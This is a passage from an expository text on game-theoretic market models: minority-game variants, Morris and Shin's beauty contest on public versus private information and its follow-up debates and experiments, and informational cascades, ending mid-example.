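The seven-agent example showed that agents overrate the tables they are not using. When the payoff is −aA, this bias is about 1 on average, because the agent's own choice is part of A and lowers the payoff of the table in use by that amount. An unused table avoids this reduction on average, since its choices match the agent's actual ones only about half the time. If the agent switches to it, the bias favours the table the agent has just left, and the agent may soon switch back. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina compare this to Murphy's law, because a table with a good score begins to do badly as soon as the agent uses it.

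To correct the bias, Marsili and colleagues gave the table each agent was using an extra reward η in every round. With η = 0 this is the original game. With η = 1 the reward cancels the bias, and agents judge both tables by what the others did. Each agent then settles on one table, and the population comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by switching tables while the others kept theirs.

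This correction can matter even in a large population, where each agent's share of the total is only about 1/N. Above the critical α, volatility falls gradually as η increases, but below it the theory predicts a sudden drop as soon as η exceeds zero. In this lower range, many patterns of behaviour balance the two sides on average, and ordinary scores do not favour any of them. Even a tiny reward favours those in which agents keep to one table. In simulations with 101 fast-learning agents and eight histories, Marsili and Challet found that volatility fell by a factor of more than 100.

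Marsili, Challet and Zecchina also estimated how steady the equilibrium can be. For agents with two tables, volatility is very unlikely to be lower than

σ²/N = (1 − 0.56/√α)²

or lower than zero when α is below about 0.32. Simulated equilibria came close to this limit. For 101 agents with m = 6 it is about 0.08, compared with about 0.2 in the original game, and with m = 10 it is 0.68 compared with about 0.9. More tables per agent make the equilibrium steadier, although in the original game they tend to make crowds worse.

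If the others' behaviour stays the same, the correction raises an agent's own average payoff as η goes from 0 to 1. Beyond 1, the agent may become attached to the worse table. Rewarding the table in use is enough, so agents do not need to work out what would have happened under every alternative. Marsili and colleagues note, however, that financial theory usually treats prices as independent of a trader's own orders. This assumption is a main cause of the swings in the crowded minority game when every agent makes it, even though it seems harmless for one small trader.

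### Common and individual histories

De Cara and Guinea tested whether agents could exploit a real regularity. In their population of 1,001 agents, some always chose +1, which gave the others a reason to choose −1 more often. When only a few agents were fixed, the others overreacted, and on average more than half of the whole population chose −1, which made it too crowded to be a good choice.

Suppose there are 50 fixed players. If the active agents have no preference after some history, about 475 of them choose −1. The other 476 join the fixed players in choosing +1, which makes 526, so −1 wins. When the history returns, many active agents switch to −1. If three-quarters of them choose it, as in the earlier estimate of the overshoot, that side has about 713 people and loses. Each side has now won once, so the record of wins favours neither. But −1 lost by a much larger margin than it won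 by, so its average attendance over the two rounds is well above half.

This overreaction stopped once there were enough fixed players. For agents with two tables, de Cara and Guinea give the threshold as approximately

N_f = N / (2^(m/2) √π)

which is about 282 fixed players for m = 2 and 141 for m = 4. Above the threshold, the fixed players' effect is too large for the active agents to remove, and the history continues to favour −1.

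The researchers then gave each agent a history of its own past choices. The swings became much smaller, and the active agents no longer overcrowded −1. Agents who shared the common history but allowed for their own effect, by rewarding the table in use, did similarly well. De Cara and Guinea suggest that both changes work because two owners of the same table can then score it differently, so its owners no longer all switch at once.

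With either change, the agents still did not fully exploit the fixed players. With 50 fixed players, about 475 active agents won in a typical round, although up to 500 could have won. Still, individual histories based on experience did better than the separate random histories in Cavagna's test, which only brought volatility back to the coin-flip level. Agents can apparently learn to offset one another without a common record, as long as their separate records contain some information about their own place in the game.

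### Traders who can stay out

The next set of changes makes the game more like a market. *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model* (Challet and Marsili, 2002) divides the agents into producers and speculators. Producers trade in every round because they need the market for their business. Speculators trade only for profit and can stay out. Physicists call this version the grand-canonical minority game, after their term for systems in which the number of particles can change.

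Each round begins with a public signal drawn at random from P possible values, and each agent has a single table that gives a choice for each signal. Speculators keep a score for their table, which changes each round by −aA − ε, where a is the table's choice, A is the net action of all agents and ε is the profit a speculator requires. They are more likely to trade when the score is high. Producers always respond to a given signal in the same way, so with few speculators the net action is largely predictable from the signal. As more speculators join, they exploit these patterns, and both predictability and volatility fall.

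With one producer for each possible signal, almost nothing predictable is left once there are about four speculators per signal. The effect of adding more speculators then depends on ε, the minimum profit they require to trade. If they require even a small profit, most of the extra speculators stay out, so the number who trade and the volatility both level off. If they will trade at a small loss, more of them keep entering and volatility rises again. So an option to stay out prevents overcrowding only if traders use it when profits disappear.

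These results hold for very large markets, where A follows a bell curve unless ε is exactly zero. In smaller simulated markets, Challet and Marsili found two well-known features of real price changes. Fat tails mean that extreme changes are much more frequent than a bell curve would predict. Volatility clustering means that large changes, whether up or down, tend to come close together in time. Both appeared when the market was barely predictable and ε was close to zero, near the model's critical point.

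With 20 speculators per signal and ε = 0.01, the probability of a net action larger than x fell as x^−2.8. The exponent in real markets is about 3. With 200 speculators per signal, the exponent fell to 1.4, which makes extreme events far too common, and the clustering disappeared.

The clustering comes from feedback between volatility and the speculators' decisions to trade. Each result changes the scores of all speculators, and a larger net action changes them more. In a turbulent period, many scores therefore rise or fall together, and speculators enter and leave the market in groups, which keeps it turbulent. The turbulence dies out if the required profit or a predictable pattern affects the scores more than these common shocks do.

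In a larger market, the common shocks are weaker relative to these steady effects. The range of conditions that produces fat tails and clustering shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), so a market 16 times as large has a range half as wide. Both also disappear if speculators react slowly. *From Minority Games to real markets* (Challet, Chessa and colleagues, 2001) also found fat tails and clustering at the critical point after removing unrealistic features of the game.

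Challet and Marsili infer that real markets operate close to such a point. But they do not explain what would keep a market there, particularly a large market, for which the range is narrow. The resemblance to real prices shows that common information and the freedom to enter or leave are enough to produce turbulent periods. It is weaker evidence that they cause such periods in real markets, because the match depends on a particular combination of market size, number of speculators and required profit.

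### A slight tendency to follow trends

In *Coordination, intermittency and trends in generalized Minority Games* (2005), Tedeschi, De Martino and Giardina looked for a more robust source of such behaviour. Their agents prefer to be in the majority when the imbalance is small and in the minority when it is large. This represents traders who follow a trend while the market is calm and become cautious when large price movements make the market seem risky. All agents share the same threshold between small and large imbalances.

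One simulation had 547 agents and an α of 0.1, which would normally produce large swings. Its threshold was so low that agents followed the majority only after the closest possible split, 274 to 273. When the history was the true record, even this slight tendency reduced volatility sharply, though the amount varied between runs. Almost all agents settled on one table. With higher thresholds, volatility rose again until it reached the high level of a game in which everybody wants to be in the majority.

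Quiet periods, in which the price moved steadily in one direction, alternated with bursts of large fluctuations in the total, switching at irregular and apparently random times. During a trend, the same side keeps winning, so the same few histories keep recurring. During a burst, all histories occur about equally often, as in the ordinary crowded game.

When random histories replaced the record, a slight tendency to follow trends no longer caused a sudden drop in volatility. Instead, volatility rose smoothly with the threshold. A trend could still form in the price, but it could not affect which history the agents saw next. Cavagna's result therefore depends on the agents' motives as well as on α. A random history is a fairly good substitute for the true one when agents only want to be in the minority, but not when they sometimes follow the majority, because the true record then lets a trend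 sustain itself.

During the calm periods, trends also make the next result partly predictable. Tedeschi and colleagues describe this as losing informational efficiency in exchange for smaller fluctuations.

### Are these traders realistic?

Marsili, Challet and Zecchina themselves raise the objection that real traders do not keep two fixed tables for life. An agent who knows the history before choosing could learn the best response to each history separately, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole table. They suggest that people simplify difficult decisions with a few rules of thumb, but concede that this may describe people choosing whether to go to a bar better than it describes financial traders. Their main defence is that the collective behaviour is statistical and should not depend much on the details of individual decisions.

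The variants partly support this defence. Fast learners in Marsili and Challet's simplest game have no tables, yet their imbalance still grows to a fixed share of the population, so the swings don't require tables. Other researchers have changed how agents turn information into choices. *Generating functional analysis of minority games with inner product strategy definitions* (2007) covers games in which agents calculate a weighted sum of public numbers instead of reading a table. Bottazzi and Devetag (1999), in *Probabilistic learning and emergent coordination in a non-cooperative game with heterogeneous agents*, gave agents a type of probabilistic learning rule that economists have widely used to describe how people behave in experimental games.

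According to Marsili and colleagues, the critical α rises with the number of tables each agent has, from about 0.34 with two to 0.84 with three and 1.34 with four. The number of rules a real trader uses is unknown and changes over time, so none of these values can be used as a threshold for an actual market. It is more reasonable to expect crowding to get worse when more traders respond quickly to the same few signals.

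A more serious objection is that markets often reward the majority in the short run, since a trader who buys a share and holds it until the next round gains if others then buy. If a(t) is her choice and A(t + 1) is the net action in the next round, her payoff is proportional to a(t)A(t + 1), not to −a(t)A(t) as in the minority game.

She does not know A(t + 1) when she trades, so she has to form an expectation of it. She does best by acting against the present majority, as in the minority game, if she expects the current imbalance to reverse, and by joining the majority if she expects it to continue. Tedeschi, De Martino and Giardina interpret the payoff rule this way. They take the minority rule to represent fundamentalists, who expect prices to return to their fundamental value, and the majority rule to represent chartists, who expect trends to continue.

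This reply supports using the minority game in market theory but limits how far its results apply. If everyone follows the majority rule, one side keeps attracting more agents, and the variance of A is proportional to N² at any learning rate. Slower reactions, which steady the total in a crowded minority game, therefore no longer do so. In earlier models where each trader permanently followed one rule or the other, the larger group mostly determined how the market behaved. The minority game's steadying effects are therefore most plausible in markets, or at times, in which most traders expect price movements to reverse.

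## Why agents who want to match each other lean too hard on public signals

A trader who expects a price to keep moving in the same direction wants to be on the same side as most other traders, so she has to predict what they will do. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the entrant whose choice came closest to the average. Entrants therefore had to guess what the others would pick, knowing that the others were guessing too, instead of following their own taste.

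In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin turned this "beauty contest" into a game in which agents also try to estimate a fundamental. These agents reason perfectly and allow for one another's behaviour, unlike those in the minority game, but they still give a public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies.

### The beauty-contest game

A very large number of agents each choose a number. Agent i wants her number a_i to be close to the fundamental θ and also close to the numbers the others choose. Her payoff is

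u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

where L_i is the average squared distance between her number and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over the whole population. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching others. Because the formula subtracts L̄, matching is a zero-sum contest, in which agents who guess the others' choices well gain exactly what the rest lose. The population as a whole therefore benefits only from numbers that are close to θ.

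Her best choice is

a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + rE_i[ā]

where E_i stands for her expectation and ā is the average action. If everyone knew θ, they would all choose it, and no one's private interest would conflict with the common one. But agents have only two imperfect signals. The public signal is y = θ + η, with precision τ_y, and each agent's private signal is x_i = θ + ε_i, with precision τ_x. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and agents know nothing else about θ.

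An agent who cared only about θ would weight the two signals by their precision:

E_i[θ] = (τ_y y + τ_x x_i) / (τ_y + τ_x)

To see what changes when r is positive, suppose that all the others put a weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on their private ones. Their private errors cancel out in the average, which leaves ā = wy + (1 − w)θ. Agent i knows y exactly, so she only has to estimate the part that depends on θ. Her best response becomes

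a_i = rw · y + (1 − rw)E_i[θ]

The first term is extra weight on y, which she adds only because the others use it. In equilibrium her total weight on y must equal w, the weight the others use. Solving for w gives

w = τ_y / (τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x)

Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium. Agents act as if the precision of their private signals were multiplied by 1 − r. If the two signals are equally precise, the weight on the public one is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5 and 0.8 when r = 0.75.

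The same result follows from what agents believe about one another's beliefs. Suppose the public signal is 100, an agent's private signal is 110, and the two are equally precise. Her best estimate of θ is 105. She expects the others' private signals to average 105, but they have all seen the public 100, so she expects their average estimate to be 102.5. By the same reasoning, she expects the others to believe that the average estimate is 101.25. Every further step halves the distance to the public signal. Her equilibrium action is a weighted average of all these expectations, in which each one counts r times as much as the one before. If r = 0.5, her action is about 103.3.

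### Why a better signal can make the average less steady

With private errors cancelling out, the average action is ā = θ + wη. Its variance around the fundamental is

Var(ā − θ) = w²/τ_y = τ_y / (τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x)²

This variance comes from a response that all agents share, so it does not shrink as more agents join. A more precise public signal has smaller errors, but agents also rely on it more. The derivative of the variance with respect to τ_y has the same sign as (1 − r)τ_x − τ_y. The variance therefore rises with public precision until it reaches its maximum of 1/[4(1 − r)τ_x] at τ_y = (1 − r)τ_x, where agents put half their weight on the public signal, and falls after that.

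The table shows two cases with τ_x = 1. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between an individual's number and θ.

| Public precision τ_y | Weight on y, r = 0 | Variance of average, r = 0 | Mean squared error, r = 0 | Weight on y, r = 0.75 | Variance of average, r = 0.75 | Mean squared error, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
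| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

When agents have no wish to match one another (r = 0), they use both signals in the best possible way, yet the variance of the average still rises from 0 to 0.25 and then falls as the public signal becomes more precise. A strong wish to match makes the peak four times as high and moves it from a public signal precision of 1 to 0.25. Once the public signal is very accurate, the wish to match makes little difference to the variance.

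### Volatility is not the same as harm

An individual's mean squared error is the variance of the average plus the dispersion of individuals around that average, (1 − w)²/τ_x. When public information is imprecise, it increases the variance of the average, but it always reduces the dispersion because agents rely less on their separate signals. With r = 0, the dispersion always falls by more than the variance rises, so people make better decisions even while their total becomes more volatile.

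With r = 0.75, the mean squared error at first rises with public precision, from 1 to 1.33. Morris and Shin show that, in general, more public precision improves welfare if and only if

τ_y > (1 − r)(2r − 1)τ_x

For r = 0.75 and τ_x = 1, the threshold is 0.125, half the precision at which volatility peaks. Between 0.125 and 0.25, a more precise public signal makes the average more volatile but leaves the population better off. If r is 0.5 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so more precise public information always helps. It also always helps if agents have no private information. More precise private signals help in every case.

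Agents' reliance on public signals looks worse if a policymaker cares only about the average, such as total investment in an economy. With 100 agents and equally precise signals, she would want them to put about 99 per cent of their weight on private signals, whose errors would almost cancel out. At r = 0.75, agents in a large population put only 20 per cent on them. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic because it assumes that private errors are independent, whereas real private signals are probably based partly on the same material.

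### How noisy the signal has to be

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, pointed out that (1 − r)(2r − 1) is never larger than one eighth, its value at r = 0.75. More public precision can therefore reduce welfare only if the error variance of the public signal is more than eight times that of one agent's private signal, or more than ten times at r = 5/8 or 7/8. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing economic data than any private agent does, and he cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

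He also compared having a public signal with having none. The signal improves welfare if τ_y exceeds (2r − 1)τ_x, which is always less than the precision of a private signal. In the table, the mean squared error for r = 0.75 returns to its starting value of 1 at a public precision of 0.5. Since some public information always exists, an economy may well start beyond the harmful region.

Svensson's objection concerns welfare and doesn't affect the volatility result. As the public signal becomes more precise, the variance of the average can keep rising until that signal is as precise as one private signal if r is close to zero, or a quarter as precise if r is 0.75. Both conditions are much less extreme than a ratio of one to eight.

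In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that when r is close to 1, a public signal must be nearly as precise as a private one to be better than none. At r = 0.95, for example, it needs at least 90 per cent of the private signal's precision. They then dropped the assumption that public and private errors are independent. In their example, two agents with r = 0.5 have private signals that share an error, as they would if both had accepted the same mistaken conventional wisdom. The central bank has two sources, one of which contains the same error. It can publish its best estimate from both sources or an estimate based only on the source without the shared error.

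If the two sources are equally accurate, the best estimate has half the error variance of the independent source. Yet the agents' mean squared error is higher when the bank publishes the best estimate (0.389) than when it publishes the independent source (0.347). Agents who rely heavily on the best estimate repeat an error that is already in their own signals, whereas the independent source helps to correct it. In this case the best estimate is as precise as each private signal, so meeting Svensson's threshold no longer rules out harm.

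The example depends on how much of the common error the bank's source contains. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the source contains only as much of this error as the private signals do, as it would if the bank simply averaged those signals. Under that assumption, the formula of Morris and colleagues gives a mean squared error of 0.2 for the best estimate, well below 0.347. So a public body needs to know which errors its audience already shares, as well as how accurate its own figures are.

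Central banks also act on the economy directly. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added such action to the game and found that it considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's case against disclosure.

### When agreement is worth having

The conclusion also depends on whether society gains when agents match one another. In Morris and Shin's game society does not gain, because one agent's gain from matching is another's loss. Angeletos and Pavan analyse a wider class of economies, including ones in which firms benefit from one another's production. They compare how agents use their information with the use that would be best for society.

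The comparison can be expressed as a choice between volatility and dispersion. The equilibrium weights in the beauty contest are exactly those that minimise

(1 − r) × variance of the average + dispersion

At r = 0.75, agents behave as if volatility were only a quarter as harmful as dispersion. Both are equally harmful to the population, so agents tolerate too much volatility. In an economy where dispersion is more harmful, a heavy weight on the public signal can be efficient. Angeletos and Pavan therefore classify economies by whether agents respond to one another more or less than is socially desirable. If the response is efficient, more precise information necessarily raises welfare, even if it makes the total more volatile.

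### Agents who want to differ

Firms that choose how much to produce face the opposite incentive. If competitors expand, the price falls and it pays to produce less. Morris and Shin write the best response for such strategic substitutes as

a_i = E_i[θ] − ρE_i[ā]

where ρ is positive and measures how strongly agents avoid what others do. The share of an agent's response that goes to the public signal is now

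τ_y / (τ_y + (1 + ρ)τ_x)

which is less than its relative precision. With equally precise signals and ρ = 1, it is a third instead of a half. A firm that sees a favourable public forecast of demand knows that every competitor has seen it and will also expand, so much of the opportunity has gone. A favourable private signal says less about what the competitors will do.

This caution makes total output less variable. For ρ = 1 and precisions of 1, the variance of average output around its full-information level is about 0.028, compared with 0.063 if firms weighted the signals by precision alone. However, individual firms' outputs differ more from one another, because firms rely more on their separate signals.

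The minority game is also a game of substitutes, but its agents overreact to the shared record because they do not account for one another's reactions to it. By contrast, each firm in equilibrium correctly anticipates how strongly the others will respond to the forecast, and can rely on a private signal instead.

Firms would have the same trouble if they learned in a similarly simple way. If they all know θ and each expects average output to be the same as last period, average output follows ā(t + 1) = θ − ρā(t), and any deviation from equilibrium changes sign and is multiplied by ρ every period. The deviation dies away if ρ is 0.5 but keeps growing if ρ is 1.5. The equilibrium weights describe a steady total only if agents can learn to predict one another.

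### Share prices and short horizons

A trader who plans to sell soon depends on what others will pay, even though simply agreeing with others earns no money. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) studies an asset that pays θ on a final date. Each generation of traders buys the asset, holds it for one period and sells it to the next, until the last, which receives θ. The earlier generations need to forecast a resale price that will depend on the next generation's forecast.

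In their simplest illustration, traders have the same public signal throughout, private signals of constant precision, and no other information. With n periods left, the price is

p = (1 − μⁿ)y + μⁿθ, where μ = τ_x / (τ_y + τ_x)

Suppose the public signal is 100, the true value is 120, and the public and private signals are equally precise. The traders' average estimate of the value is 110 in every period. But the price is 102.5 with three periods left, 105 with two and 110 with one, before the asset pays 120. In the early periods, traders pay less than their average estimate.

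What a person expects today to believe tomorrow must match what she believes today, since otherwise she would change her mind now. This rule does not hold for average beliefs across people with different information. Each trader expects the next generation's average opinion to be closer to the public signal than her own is, and this effect shifts the price towards the public signal once for every generation still to come.

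Allen and colleagues find the same bias in a fuller model in which risk-averse traders learn from past prices. Random changes in the supply of the asset keep prices from fully revealing its value. They also find that prices respond to changes in the fundamental more slowly than average opinion does. This resembles momentum, the tendency of real share prices to keep moving in the same direction for up to about a year.

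Heavy reliance on public information can therefore make prices too sluggish as well as too volatile. Any error in the public signal affects everybody's valuation, and news that reaches traders only through private signals enters the price slowly. The mechanism depends on traders having short horizons. Allen and colleagues consider this realistic, partly because professionals who manage other people's money may have reasons to focus on the near future.

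Traders' overreliance on public signals does not imply that companies should disclose less. *Keynesian Beauty Contest, Accounting Disclosure, and Market Efficiency* (Gao, 2007) solves a version of this model with two trading periods and a company that publishes a signal about its value. Short-term traders give the signal too much weight, but a more precise signal always brings the price closer to the fundamental, measured by mean squared error.

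Gao's formulas show why in an example where the traders' risk tolerance and the precisions of the private signals, the disclosure and the random supply all equal 1. The disclosure then has a weight of 0.58 in the price, compared with 0.33 if traders held the share until it paid out. Errors in the disclosure add 0.34 to the mean squared error of the price. But the disclosure also cuts the contribution of random supply from 4 to 0.70, because better-informed traders are more willing to take the other side of uninformed orders. The total therefore falls from 4 to about 1.04.

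Gao attributes the contrast with Morris and Shin to how the overweighting arises. In their game, agents overweight the public signal relative to the private one by a factor of 1/(1 − r), however noisy the public signal is. In his market, traders overuse a disclosure only because they expect others to find it useful, so the factor shrinks when the disclosure is noisier. In the example above, it falls from 2.8 to 2.4 if the disclosure's precision drops from 1 to 0.25. This change seems too small to explain the whole result. Under Gao's condition, a fixed factor would have to exceed 16 for a noisy disclosure to do harm in this example. Most of the benefit seems to come from the smaller effect of random supply, which has no counterpart in the beauty-contest game.

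Gao's conclusion applies to competitive markets in which no trader is large enough to move the price. He mentions a possible exception, accounting rules that require banks to value their assets at current market prices. Under these rules, one bank's sales lower the values that other banks report and may push them to sell too. Banks then have a direct reason to match one another, which is closer to the beauty contest, where r is fixed.

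### When public information replaces private research

So far the precision of private signals has been fixed, but research costs money, and an agent who expects to rely on a public signal has less reason to do her own. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, lets agents choose τ_x before they play the beauty-contest game. If every unit of precision costs the same amount c, they choose

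τ_x = 1/√c − τ_y/(1 − r)

until this reaches zero. With r = 0.75, each unit of public precision displaces four units of private precision.

The effect on volatility is large. Substituting this τ_x into the earlier formula gives a variance of cτ_y/(1 − r)² for the average action, which rises with public precision until private research stops. With c = 1 and r = 0.75, the variance reaches 4 at a public precision of 0.25, compared with 1 if private precision had stayed at 1. The mean squared error of individual actions also rises from 1 to 4, because agents who once had good private information now all rely on one poor public signal.

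Welfare still improves in this example once research costs are counted. Earlier work by Colombo and Femminis, which Ui extends, showed that welfare always improves when the cost per unit is constant. Agents do part of their research to get ahead in a contest that has no value for the population as a whole, so the savings from doing less research outweigh the loss of accuracy.

Ui shows that this reassuring result depends on a constant cost per unit of precision. If each extra unit costs more than the last, agents cut back less on private information when public information improves, and save less. Welfare can then fall if r exceeds 0.75 when costs are proportional to the square of precision, or if r exceeds two thirds when they are proportional to the cube. The more steeply costs rise, the closer this threshold comes to 0.5, its value in the original game with fixed private information.

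All these welfare results cover only the agents in the game. Anyone else who depends on the average, such as a company whose investment plans respond to its share price, suffers from the extra volatility without sharing in the savings on research.

### What people do in the laboratory

Real people may not reason about one another as thoroughly as these models assume. *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) tested this with 288 participants, mainly students in Strasbourg. In each round, the computer paired them at random and drew an unknown number between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw the same public hint, and each also saw a private one. Every hint was within 10 of the true number. Each participant then chose a number and lost points according to its squared distance from the true number, their partner's choice, or both.

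When the two hints are equally precise, theory predicts a weight of 1/(2 − r) on the public one. When only the true number mattered (r = 0), participants gave it a weight of 0.48 to 0.49, close to the correct 0.5. At r = 0.25 the predicted weight was 0.57, but the average was 0.51 to 0.52. At r = 0.5 the prediction was 0.67, but the average was between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on the sessions and the stage of the game. Participants showed no sign of moving towards the prediction with practice.

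Participants kept using their private hints even when only agreement counted (r = 1). They could have agreed perfectly by always choosing the public number, but they gave it a weight of only 0.67 to 0.82.

Cornand and Heinemann explain the results mainly by limited reasoning. A person who does not consider that her partner has seen the same public hint gives both hints equal weight. The best response to such a partner at r = 0.5 is to put a weight of 0.625 on the public hint, which is closer to the observed weights than the equilibrium weight is. Participants also underestimated how much the public hint revealed about their partner's beliefs. If everyone reasoned only this far, more precise public information would always raise welfare in Morris and Shin's game. Limited reasoning also weakens the case for giving precise information to only some traders, which Cornand and Heinemann have argued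 for elsewhere.

People also react less than predicted when they choose which information to study. In *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019), participants in groups of six divided their attention between two sources, one with errors largely common to everyone and one with entirely individual errors. More attention to a source reduced the private noise with which a participant saw it. With a strong incentive to match others (r = 0.85), participants were predicted to study only the common source and give it a weight of 0.87, but on average they gave it 76 per cent of their attention and a weight of 0.64. With no reward for matching, they were predicted to give the common source no attention and a weight of 0.25, but on average they gave it 33 per cent of their attention and a weight of 0.37.

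The wish to match therefore increased both attention and weight, the "double overreaction" of the title, but by less than in theory. Baeriswyl and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the others to do. Under the matching reward, the weight was low mainly because participants expected others to rely on the common source less than theory implied. This expectation lowered the weight by about 14 percentage points, and insufficient attention lowered it by another 10.

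These two experiments suggest that overreaction is weaker than in the models. This result changes when the public signal is less accurate than the private one. *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2015) varied the public signal's accuracy in an experiment with 108 participants, again in groups of six. Private hints were always within 10 of the true number, while public hints were within 5, 10 or 20. In every round, participants gave their best estimate of the number and then chose an action that also earned points for matching the others. The table shows the average weight on the public hint, with the theoretical weight in brackets.

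| Largest error in the public hint | Best estimate | Action, r = 0.5 | Action, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.17) | 0.61 (0.41) |
| 10 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| 5 | 0.72 (0.90) | 0.75 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.98) |

Participants relied too much on poor public hints and too little on good ones, even in their best estimates, where matching didn't matter. The instructions had told them the exact range of errors. The wish to match increased the weight they gave the public hint in every case. Participants with an r of 0.5 gave the least accurate hint almost three times its equilibrium weight.

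Squaring the average weights and multiplying by the variance of the public error gives a rough estimate of the volatility this would cause in a large population. For r = 0.85, theory implies a variance of about 22 with the least accurate hint, 25 with the middle one and 8 with the most accurate, so a moderate improvement in a poor signal makes the average slightly more volatile. The weights people actually used imply variances of about 50, 19 and 6. Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that it may be better to withhold inaccurate public information altogether, because people give it too much weight even when they have no reason to match one another.

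## When agents infer information from what others do

Agents can learn about a fundamental by watching one another, because an action partly reveals the agent's private signal. A public record of past actions is therefore a public signal that the agents produce themselves. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed that people who watch one another may soon stop using their own information. This can happen even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody gains from conformity itself.

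### How a cascade starts

Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new crop. The crop is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopting it is profitable only if it is good. Each person has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals.

Ana decides first. Her signal is good, so she adopts. Ben can work out what her signal was. If his own is also good, he adopts, and if it is bad, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts as well. Carol comes next, and her signal is bad. She compares how likely it is that she would see two adoptions and a bad signal in each case:

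- if the crop is good, 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) × 0.3 = 0.1785
- if the crop is bad, 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) × 0.7 = 0.1365

The probability that the crop is good is 0.1785/(0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57 per cent, so Carol adopts against her own signal. If Ben always followed his signal in a tie, the two adoptions would reveal two good signals, and the probability would be 70 per cent.

Carol would also have adopted with a good signal, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing new from her choice. He has the same public evidence she had, so he adopts whatever his signal, and so does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, which begins when a person's action no longer depends on their private signal. The 999 adoptions that the thousandth person may see contain no more information than the first two.

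Cascades start quickly. Under the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues, the chance that no cascade has begun is 21 per cent after two people and 0.04 per cent after ten. About a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice, only slightly better than the 30 per cent error rate of one person deciding alone. If 100 people revealed their signals instead, the majority of signals would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

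The total also becomes much more variable. If the crop is good and 100 people each follow their own signal, the variance of the net action per agent is 0.84. In a cascade it is about 74, because nearly everyone adopts or nearly everyone refuses. The whole population now shares Ana's and Ben's private errors.

A small improvement in one person's information can make the group's choices less accurate overall. If Ana's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, Ben should copy her even when his signal disagrees. The whole population then follows Ana and is wrong 29 per cent of the time. If her accuracy is 69 per cent, Ben follows his own signal, later people can learn from both choices, and the error rate falls to about 20 per cent.

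These results depend partly on how little a yes-or-no choice reveals. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that behaviour generally converges on the right action if people can choose from a continuous range. When a farmer decides how many acres to plant, for example, others can infer how confident she is and notice even small changes in her confidence.

### Why a long cascade is easy to reverse

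A weak public signal can break a cascade because the cascade rests on so little evidence. Suppose 1,000 people have adopted the crop. Then a government laboratory publishes an unfavourable result from a test that is right 65 per cent of the time, which makes it less accurate than any one person's private signal. Someone whose private signal is also bad now puts the probability that the crop is good at only 41 per cent, so she refuses it. Someone with a good signal still adopts. Choices depend on private signals again, so they start to add information to the public record.

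If the next person after the unfavourable test adopts, the old cascade resumes at once. If two people in a row refuse, a cascade of refusals begins. In this example, the test reverses a mistaken cascade of adoptions in about 62 per cent of cases and a correct one in about 11 per cent.

The prevailing choice may even change more often than the better option does. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which people's own signals are right 90 per cent of the time. After 100 people have chosen, there is a 5 per cent chance that the better option has changed. Everyone knows this but nobody can observe whether it has, so people start to pay attention to their own signals again. The prevailing choice then has at least a 9 per cent chance of reversing, nearly twice the chance that the better option changed.

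Repeated disclosure eventually leads people to the right choice. When private signals are right 75 per cent of the time and there is no public information, a population of 1,000 ends up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public signal that is as accurate as a private one, and to 98 per cent with an average of ten.

### Disclosure before the first choice

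Once a cascade has begun, everyone who has yet to choose welcomes public information, because the choices of others no longer tell them anything. Before the first choice, it can do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove this with an example in which adoption costs 0.555 and is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Private signals can be low, middling or high, with these probabilities:

| | Low | Middling | High |
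|---|---|---|---|
| If the value is 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| If the value is 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A middling signal raises the expected value to 0.56, just enough for Ana to adopt. If Ben sees her refuse, he therefore knows her signal was low. Before he knows his own signal or her choice, his expected profit is 0.0425.

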